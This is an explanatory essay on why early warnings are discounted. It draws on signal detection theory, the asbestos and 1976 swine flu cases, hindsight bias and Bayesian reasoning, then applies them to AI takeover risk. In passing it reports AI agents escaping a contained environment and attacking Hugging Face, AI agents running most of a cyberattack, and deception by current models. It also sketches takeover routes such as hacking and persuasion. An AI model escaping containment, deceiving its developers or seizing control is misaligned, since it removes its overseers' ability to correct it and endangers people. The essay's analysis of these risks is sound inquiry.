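# Why people and institutions discount early warnings about AI risk

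## What is an early warning, and what does it mean to discount one?

An early warning is a claim, made before decisive evidence exists, that something may cause serious harm. Examples include a factory inspector's report that a new dust seems to be making workers ill and a computer scientist's argument that future artificial intelligence (AI) may escape human control. Once decisive evidence supports such a claim, it is a finding rather than an early warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies on environmental, workplace and consumer hazards, used the term in much this way. The agency asked an expert on each hazard to date the early warnings, trace how people used the information or failed to use it, and describe the costs and benefits that followed.

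Discounting a warning means giving it little weight, in belief or in action. A smoker may believe a doctor's warning but keep smoking, while a homeowner who thinks a flood is unlikely may still buy insurance. Discounting can be reasonable, since some warnings are wrong. Warnings about AI are unusually hard to judge because the most serious ones concern human extinction and some of the people giving them built the technology.

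### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists and engineers sort warnings with a scheme from signal detection theory, the study of how people and instruments tell a signal from background noise. The scheme classifies each case by whether anyone warned and whether there was a harm to warn about, which gives four combinations. A kitchen smoke alarm can illustrate each one.

| | Harm comes unless someone acts | No harm would have come |
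|---|---|---|
| **Warning given** | Hit: the alarm sounds and a pan is on fire | False alarm: the alarm sounds because of burnt toast |
| **No warning given** | Miss: a pan is on fire and the alarm has a dead battery | Correct rejection: the alarm stays silent on an ordinary evening |

The columns depend on what would have happened without protective action. If the cook hears the alarm and smothers the burning pan, the alarm still counts as a hit, even though the house is standing the next morning. Warnings that work can look like false alarms afterwards, because a harm that people prevented leaves much the same record as one that was never coming.

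The table can also classify how people respond to a warning, with "acted" and "did not act" as the rows. If a fire alarm sounds during a real fire and the tenant stays in bed, the alarm counts as a hit and the tenant's response counts as a miss.

*Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) applies the scheme to people in burning buildings, who have to pick out the signs of fire from everything else they see, hear and smell. Experience of an earlier fire may lower the threshold at which a person reacts, which raises both hits and false alarms. A more complex environment adds noise, which makes the signs harder to detect and leads to more misses. Someone who wants fewer misses from the same evidence has to accept more false alarms.

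### Where a warning can fail

People may fail to notice a warning, notice it but not believe it, believe it but rank it below other concerns, or rank it high and still not act. Suppose a fire alarm sounds in an office. A programmer in headphones does not hear it. An accountant hears it and assumes it is a drill. A manager believes there is a fire but wants to finish a call with a client. A receptionist goes straight to the stairs and finds the door locked.

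All four are still inside, but for different reasons. The programmer hasn't noticed the alarm, the accountant assumes from past experience that it's a drill, the manager has a competing demand, and the receptionist has no way out. A louder alarm would help only the programmer. Visible smoke would persuade the accountant and probably the manager to leave, but it wouldn't help the receptionist. The accountant's guess is reasonable, because, as Kinateder and colleagues point out, a person who takes a fire alarm for a drill is right most of the time.

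Researchers divide the response to a warning into different steps. Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman, writing for managers about foreseeable disasters, use three, which West lists in *Best In Brief* as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Recognition here includes both noticing a warning and believing it, but it helps to separate the two because warnings go unheard and get rejected for different reasons. Fire researchers use more steps. In their Protective Action Decision Model, a person first perceives a cue, attends to it and understands it, then asks five questions: is the threat real, do I need to protect myself, what could I do, which option is best, and must I do it now?

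In practice, people discount warnings for a mix of reasons. Riad, Norris and Ruback surveyed hurricane survivors and found that 58% had chosen not to evacuate in the face of a severe threat. Kinateder and colleagues report that the most important reasons were that people had not seen the hurricane as serious, had felt confident that they were as safe where they were as anywhere else, or had avoided thinking about it. People who thought the hurricane wasn't serious disbelieved the warning, but those who felt just as safe where they were could have accepted the entire forecast and still doubted that leaving would help.

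Governments show the same mixture. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) describes failures at several points in the response to the coronavirus in early 2020. Some American officials seem to have discounted warnings because they suspected political bias about China. European officials may have underestimated the virus because they had planned for influenza, and many remembered accusations that Britain had overreacted to the mild swine flu of 2009. British officials at first thought lockdowns like those in China and Italy were inconceivable, so they did not study them in depth.

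Meyer does not blame only the people who received the warnings. He and his co-authors studied cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014 and found that writers on conflict tend to overestimate how many warnings there were. Many warnings were vague or hedged, and many experts are content if officials hear and understand them, without pressing them to accept the advice and act on it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once it is known, makes these problems easy to overlook.

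The distinction between disbelief and inaction also appears inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026. According to TheWrap, he wrote that many people at Anthropic's rival OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but kept building because they felt locked in a race.

### Warnings about AI since 1951

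Such warnings are almost as old as the computer. In one of the earliest, a talk of about 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Readers still disagree about how much he was joking. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's work, dismissed these passages in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff".

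In the journal *Science* in 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), added a more practical worry: if people start a machine and cannot interfere with it in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machine intelligence could grow quickly, because a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and these could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

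The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk to web developers, summarizes the book's argument that, given a few modest assumptions, an intelligence explosion is inevitable and dangerous. The danger, in this summary, is that the resulting machine would have its own goals and might pursue them by manipulating people or using their bodies as raw material. The speaker called this the alarmist view, but conceded that it needed an answer because enough people took it seriously, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

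In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence version of this warning. It urged the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", alongside threats like pandemics and nuclear war. A column in The Progressive recalls the signing and complains that nobody has heeded the statement since. The statement gave neither a probability nor a date, which made it easier to sign but left readers with little they could later check.

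The warnings of 2026 do come with dates. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer the lectures are named after, said that superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

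Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He compares the odds of a takeover to a coin flip, but only for a world that builds AI as quickly and as easily as it can. He hopes the true figure is much lower, but still calls the risk "exceptionally high" under realistic policies.

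In September, Christiano had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). If he still held roughly that view in November, his warning of "high risk" left about an 85% chance that no such loss of control would happen by late 2029. A 15% risk is still high, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. But a listener who hears the warning as a prediction that catastrophe will happen has misunderstood it, and may then reject a claim Christiano did not make.

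### Which harm, and whether the doubt is justified

Besides takeover, people warn about misuse, loss of control and economic disruption. In misuse, people do damage with the help of AI. The Progressive gives the example of a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which AI agents carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. In loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. TheWrap recounts how, in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On economic disruption, Hinton compares the coming upheaval in work to the Industrial Revolution in Global News' *Why the ‘godfather of AI’ says Industrial Revolution-style job changes loom* (2024).

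One person may give several of these warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned both that malign actors could use AI to make bioweapons and that superintelligence could wipe out humanity (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). A listener can believe the warning about bioweapons and doubt the one about superintelligence, because the evidence differs. Criminals and states already misuse AI, and new machines have put people out of work before. The evidence for loss of control so far consists only of incidents with what Paul Christiano called "very small-scale harms" (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*). He extrapolates from these incidents to argue that similar behaviour in much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm.

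The harms partly overlap, however. Christiano's account of how AI systems could overpower human institutions includes hacking, political persuasion, drones and new weapons. Evidence that AI can help a criminal with these things is therefore also some evidence that it could take control, though it doesn't show whether a system would try.

Nearer harms can also draw attention away from distant ones. TheWrap asks why anyone would attend to a threat that might emerge within a decade when AI could take their job, raise the price of their next laptop or bring a data centre to their town. Someone with these worries has accepted one warning about AI and may have little attention left for another as a result, which should not be counted as disbelief.

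It is still unclear whether discounting the gravest warnings is a mistake, and the next few years may not settle it. If there is no AI takeover by the end of 2029, that would be consistent with a forecast that gave one a 15% chance, and it could also mean that precautions worked.

People have discounted a warning of global catastrophe before and been right. In 1945, as American physicists prepared to test the atomic bomb, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. According to Idle Words, physicists at Los Alamos worked through the nuclear reactions, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. They understood the physics well enough to trust the calculation. No one can yet do an equivalent calculation for AI. Christiano says that there is no quantitative model of a takeover and no reference class, meaning a set of comparable past events from which to estimate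 a frequency, so any figure is a subjective opinion. Hinton has put the chance that AI takes over at 10 to 20% and called this a "wild guess". In the same remarks, reported by Fortune, he said that nearly all experts can agree the chance is very likely above 1% and below 99%.

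## How are responses to early warnings studied, and what do past cases show?

Researchers use five main methods. A case history follows one hazard from the first warning to the outcome. It can show who knew what and when, but not how often warnings prove right. In an experiment, researchers change one thing, such as the wording of a warning, and compare the responses of randomly assigned groups. This can establish a cause, though a student judging an invented risk for ten minutes may not behave like a minister facing a real one. Surveys record what large numbers of people believe or intend, which may differ from what they do. In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for future events and the organisers score them afterwards. These show who forecasts well, but only on questions that have an answer within a few years. Statistical studies of real warnings count hits, misses and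 false alarms, but they need a record of a frequent hazard, such as tornadoes, and no such record exists for an AI takeover.

The European Environment Agency based *Late lessons from early warnings* on case histories. For the 2001 volume, it chose 14 well-known hazards and gave every author the same four questions, on the first credible warning, the response to it, the costs and who bore them, and the lessons for later decisions. In its *Introduction*, the agency asked for conclusions based on "the spirit of the times" rather than on hindsight, and disclosed that most of the authors had taken part in the events. For example, Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. Participants know details that outsiders would miss, but they also have a stake in how the events are told. According to the agency's *Introduction* (2013) to the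 second volume, authors worked from seven questions, outside experts reviewed the cases, and a new chapter covered false alarms.

### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that endangered health. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and seen jagged, glass-like particles, and other doctors had blamed the work for damaged lungs. In the agency's chapter, *Asbestos*, David Gee and Morris Greenberg call this the earliest account of the hazard. They write that officials ignored Deane's report, though nobody had refuted it.

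A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man of 33 with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said ten people had been working in the dustiest room when he started there, and he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now said to be taking considerable trouble to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, also to little effect.

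The inquiry had some reason to doubt one patient's story but less excuse for not checking it, because finding out whether nine people had died would have taken very little effort. Gee and Greenberg argue that the government could also have run long-term surveys of workers' health. But Deane wrote in 1898 that reliable death statistics for any one factory were practically unattainable with the time inspectors then had.

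The British Factory Department looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay the resulting claims, while the department would not.

Warnings about asbestos disease were no longer early after 1930, when two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, published a study of 363 workers. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The figure was 66% among those employed for 20 years or more and zero among those employed for less than four. The true rates were probably higher, since the inspectors examined only people still at work and missed those who had left because they were ill. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. From then on, the government accepted that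 asbestos caused asbestosis but did too little to prevent it. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, not the people who installed or handled the product, and the authorities brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years.

Later warnings were about cancer. Doctors reported lung cancer in asbestos workers from the 1930s, and Germany made it grounds for compensation in 1943. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale. The company's directors tried to suppress the study. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 people with mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the membranes around the lungs or abdominal organs. All but two had been near asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. Most experts accepted the link by 1964, but Britain's new rules in 1969 still took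 no account of cancer. The government tightened them after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos plant for a few months. Britain decided on a complete ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report, and the European Union followed in 1999.

By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in western Europe over the next 35 years. Gee and Greenberg put the cost of 400,000 deaths at €400 billion, using the €1 million per life common in transport studies. They also cite a Dutch estimate, made for Greenpeace, that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the country's expected 52,600 victims. But asbestos also had benefits. It had slowed fires, insulated boilers and improved brakes, and in 1967 *The Lancet*, a British medical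 journal, argued that it could save more lives than it could possibly endanger.

Two errors of reasoning recurred in responses to warnings about asbestos. The first was to dismiss evidence of harm as outdated. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so evidence about the dust of 1930 arrived around 1955, when factories were cleaner. Managers could then reply that it concerned past conditions, and nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years. Murray had offered much the same reassurance in 1906. The second error was to point to healthy old workers, which left out those who had died. Factory staff told Gee, who visited asbestos plants as a union adviser in the 1980s, about the pensioners who still came to the annual party. Deane had warned against this mistake in 1898.

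The first of these errors could easily recur with AI. Companies replace their models within months, so a developer can usually respond to evidence of bad behaviour by saying that it comes from an older model. This objection will sometimes be valid, as similar objections about dust sometimes were.

### Cases chosen because harm followed

The asbestos case shows that officials can discount a sound warning for decades, with enormous harm as a result. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the agency chose hazards whose harm was already well established. All 14 cases in the 2001 volume were real hazards that officials failed to act on in time. The editors also looked for false alarms and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but judged none of the suggestions good enough to include.

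If officials ignored every warning they received and 14 proved right, a book about those 14 would describe one avoidable disaster after another. The book would be the same whether the officials had received 20 warnings or 2,000, but ignoring them all would be foolish if there were 20 and perhaps sensible if there were 2,000.

The same selection makes causes hard to identify. Even if weak early evidence and resistance from industry turn up in every miss, they may not explain the failure, because they may be just as common where the warning was wrong or where people acted on it in time. Successes would help settle this, but they are harder to find. Cynthia Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that "a non-event attracts no attention" and that a government can rarely prove that a good forecast averted a disaster.

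The agency's introduction describes one success. In 1854 the physician John Snow blamed a London cholera outbreak on water from a pump in Broad Street, and the authorities removed the pump's handle the next day. Most experts believed cholera spread through the air, and the Royal College of Physicians had considered Snow's theory and called it "untenable". Snow was right, but the volume has no chapter on the many people who disagree with most experts and turn out to be wrong.

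### How hindsight sharpens a warning

Readers of Deane's report today know about the deaths that followed, so they may find it more convincing than an official could have in 1898. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the event had ended. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read a false ending. The table shows the English-speaking students' average answers for the Nepal passage.

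| Outcome | Probability given by students told no outcome | Probability given by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, the reported outcome seemed more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those told that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses, while those told that the Gurkhas had won thought it fairly unimportant.

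Some of this could be legitimate learning, since an outcome is evidence about what was likely. So Fischhoff asked new groups to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points on average. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had answered, the rise was 8.7 points. Someone writing a case history has a similar task to this last group, because they must also work out how things looked to people who did not know the ending. The agency's request to judge by the spirit of the times resembles Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome, which did little to reduce the effect.

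Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of other experiments and real-world settings, and that warning people about it makes no discernible difference. The bias probably exists, but nobody can say how much it distorts a particular history.

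For asbestos, hindsight matters most in judging the warnings made between 1898 and 1918, when the evidence consisted of dust under a microscope, scattered reports of deaths and a few experiments on rats. It matters much less after 1930, because the finding that two thirds of long-serving workers had scarred lungs was alarming even without hindsight.

Hindsight also hides the competing evidence. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that pointed to the Japanese attack of December 1941, from noise, the clues that pointed elsewhere. American agencies held many signals, but these were scattered across several offices. Bureaucracy slowed some of them, and secrecy kept others from people who could have used them. The signals also competed with clues that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Some of that noise was accurate, because Japan did move south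 that same week. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but that before it the same clue has several possible meanings.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl disputes Wohlstetter's explanation and bases his own on comparisons of failures with successes. For example, he compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when the Americans were ready. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, he found that analysts presented information in both cases, but only the commanders before Midway were receptive to it. Another review, from Air University Press, adds that precise tactical intelligence was lacking before Pearl Harbor. If Dahl is right, better sorting of clues would not have been enough. Without the Midway comparison, his explanation would be hard to distinguish from Wohlstetter's.

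### The search for false alarms

In 2013 the agency added a chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the cases missing from the first volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Most came from a handful of books by critics of regulation.

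Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence meant 67% or more, on a scale borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bans, restrictions and warning labels all counted as measures, but ordering more research did not. For each case, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, then journal articles.

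| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | There is evidence of harm | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised the alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | The critic overlooked another hazard from the same source | 7 | Nuclear power |
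| Trade-off between risks | Reducing one risk may raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | Regulators acted and the suspected risk was not there | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to people. Food irradiation uses radiation to kill pests and bacteria. American regulators were slow to allow it after animal studies in the 1960s seemed to show harm, which later reviews did not confirm. Hansen and Tickner count this as a false alarm only for consumers, because they could not rule out risks to workers. The third case is Southern leaf corn blight, a plant disease. After it devastated the American harvest, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 in case it returned. The disease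 did return, but it did far less damage than predicted, probably because the weather had changed.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

The fourth case is the best documented. In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new flu strain similar to the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people.

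Scientists had several reasons to expect worse. New strains tended to appear at low levels late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. Some researchers believed that major epidemics came every eleven years, which put the next one at about 1977, and others believed that the deadliest strains came back after 60 or 70 years. Every new strain seen until then had been followed by a major epidemic.

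In March, most members of the committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One member proposed making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The CDC's director, David Sencer, reportedly discussed this with a few colleagues during a break and rejected it, because many people might fall ill or die before the vaccine reached them. Something similar had happened in 1957, when a pandemic arrived early and only about a quarter of the vaccine had been given.

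Sencer recommended that the federal government buy 200 million doses and leave the states to organise the injections. This would cost about $135 million. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 people in the country and cost it $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 and cost $3.9 billion. President Ford met the country's leading flu experts on 24 March, and they backed the plan unanimously, though many of them felt that he had already made up his mind. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. Congress provided the money with little debate.

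British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A study of monkeys also suggested that the virus was mild. Scientists on the programme knew about the British result. According to Sencer, they reconsidered the plan three times but went ahead with it.

About 40 million Americans had received the swine flu vaccine when doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, among those vaccinated. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The rate was about one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million among everyone else. The CDC suspended the vaccination programme, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The federal government had spent over $100 million and the states about $24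 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed and probably cost another $100 million. The country also gained a national disease surveillance system and a better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, given what scientists believed and how many people might have died. Their argument is a fair defence of making the vaccine but a weaker one of giving it to healthy people, which could have waited at least until the committee had openly discussed the proposal to store it. Sencer may have been right that storage was too slow, but neither the full committee nor the president heard that argument tested.

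### Are false alarms rare?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the last chapter of the 2013 volume, uses their count of four false alarms in 88 cases to support acting earlier, even if that means more false alarms. The count is weak evidence because it depends heavily on how Hansen and Tickner define a false alarm.

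The definition counts only alarms that led to regulation, so it leaves out scares like the one over the MMR vaccine. No health agency withdrew the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, and large studies found no link with autism. Most people would call that a harmful false alarm. The definition also requires high confidence that the suspected product is harmless, which matters even more because harmlessness is very hard to show. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A harmless product that falls under suspicion is therefore likely to end up among the 32 undecided cases and stay there. The figure of four false alarms excludes both these cases and the 11 unregulated alarms. If all of them proved groundless, the total would be 47, though that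 is an extreme assumption.

Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. For example, they list monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring, as a real risk, and not everyone would agree.

The four cases also cannot show how often warnings prove false, because nobody has counted all the warnings ever made. The 88 are complaints about regulation, so four in 88 is the share of complaints that held up when checked. The misses in *Late lessons* are hand-picked too, so the two lists cannot show whether false alarms or misses are more common.

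The search did provide good evidence against the critics' own lists. Critics of regulation had every reason to put forward their best examples, yet at least 28 of the 88 involved real risks. The search provides weaker evidence about what would happen if governments acted sooner. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false alarms, and a regulator that waits for strong evidence will produce few of them. One that acted on weaker evidence would produce more, but the 88 cases can't be used to estimate how many.

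## When is it reasonable to doubt an early warning?

Nobody has counted all past warnings, so a listener cannot look up how often they prove right and has to judge each one on its merits. How much a warning should change the listener's mind depends on how likely the danger seemed beforehand, and on how much more likely the messenger was to warn if the danger was real than if it was not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

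If 50 of 1,000 suspected dangers are real, the prior, meaning the probability that a danger is real before anyone warns of it, is 5%. If experts warn of 90% of the real dangers and 30% of the others, they will give 45 correct warnings and 285 false ones. Someone who hears one of these 330 warnings should therefore raise their belief that the danger is real from 5% to about 14%.

If the messenger benefits from causing alarm and would warn with probability 0.8 even without any danger, there are still 45 correct warnings but 760 mistaken ones, and belief rises only to about 5.6%. This messenger notices real dangers just as often, but the warning is weaker evidence because the listener would probably have heard it even if there were no danger.

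In terms of odds, the calculation is a single multiplication:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

The expert's warning should triple every listener's odds that the danger is real, but listeners who began with very different estimates will still disagree. Someone who began at 0.1% should move to 0.3%, and someone who began at 20% should move to 43%. Both can have judged the expert correctly. Either may also have reason to act on the danger while thinking it is probably not real, depending on how much harm would come from ignoring a real danger or acting on a false one.

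### Low base rates and missing evidence

The best argument for a low prior is that people have feared most important technologies and none has ended civilisation, so anyone who dismissed every past prediction of technological apocalypse would have been right each time. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, wrote for GZERO Media in September 2026 that scribes once destroyed printing presses for fear of losing their jobs, and that newspapers worried about radio keeping children up late.

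That record is less reassuring than it looks, because if a technology had destroyed a civilisation, nobody there would be left to count it. A new danger also has no base rate. Before 1945 no single bomb had destroyed a city, but that history was no guide to what an atomic bomb would do to Hiroshima.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use AI's novelty as an argument against the warnings. They argue that the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Theory doesn't provide a reliable estimate either. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how impacts become rarer as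 their energy rises. AI has no equivalent, as Christiano also says, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

Forecasters' records on other questions cannot show whose estimate of AI risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second. Someone could therefore routinely exaggerate very small risks for a lifetime without being detected.

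Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently call it small. Englander added that the same uncertainty undercuts their claim that restrictions on AI would increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a ban, but it doesn't settle what a private citizen should believe.

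Another reason to doubt a warning is that nobody can yet test the mechanism it depends on. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport responds to Anthropic employees who had warned that AI might kill billions of people. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough.

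Missing evidence should reassure us only to the extent that we would expect to have found it by now if the danger were real. Suppose we think a technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that a harmless one would never show signs of danger. If tests had a 90% chance of revealing a real danger and found nothing, our estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If they had only a 10% chance, it should fall only to 4.5%. The British officials who found too little evidence against asbestos in 1917 were closer to the second case, because the diseases it causes take decades to appear. The risk of an AI takeover is similar, because nobody can observe a superintelligence misbehaving before one exists. Researchers can look for earlier signs, such as deception by weaker systems, and have found some, but they disagree about what these mean.

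### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a fuller case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal despite their large effects. In their view, people can keep control of AI as they did of earlier technologies, and it will take decades to change the economy. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and then workers and institutions have to learn to use them. American factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

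Narayanan and Kapoor expect that caution about deploying AI will prevent a catastrophe. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let a similar system run a factory. A system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

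They describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, as a "speculative" risk. They mean that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. A speculative risk can therefore deserve close attention. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were studying them.

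Much of this case depends on organisations testing AI before they rely on it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that they do, citing an untested update to a major website's built-in chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted offensive messages for hours. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their claim concerns high-stakes uses, and a chatbot posting insults is not one. Still, the company skipped the kind of test that is supposed to keep unreliable systems out of high-stakes uses.

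Slow adoption also protects better against mass unemployment than against an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a May 2026 essay that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is why they want governments to strengthen society's defences. An AI system that had escaped control would not have to wait either. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without any customer having put them in charge of anything.

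Many warnings assume that AI will soon do AI research and so improve itself. The two authors have also tested, with colleagues, whether agents can do such research yet. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026), they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with over half of their budget for running the models unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work.

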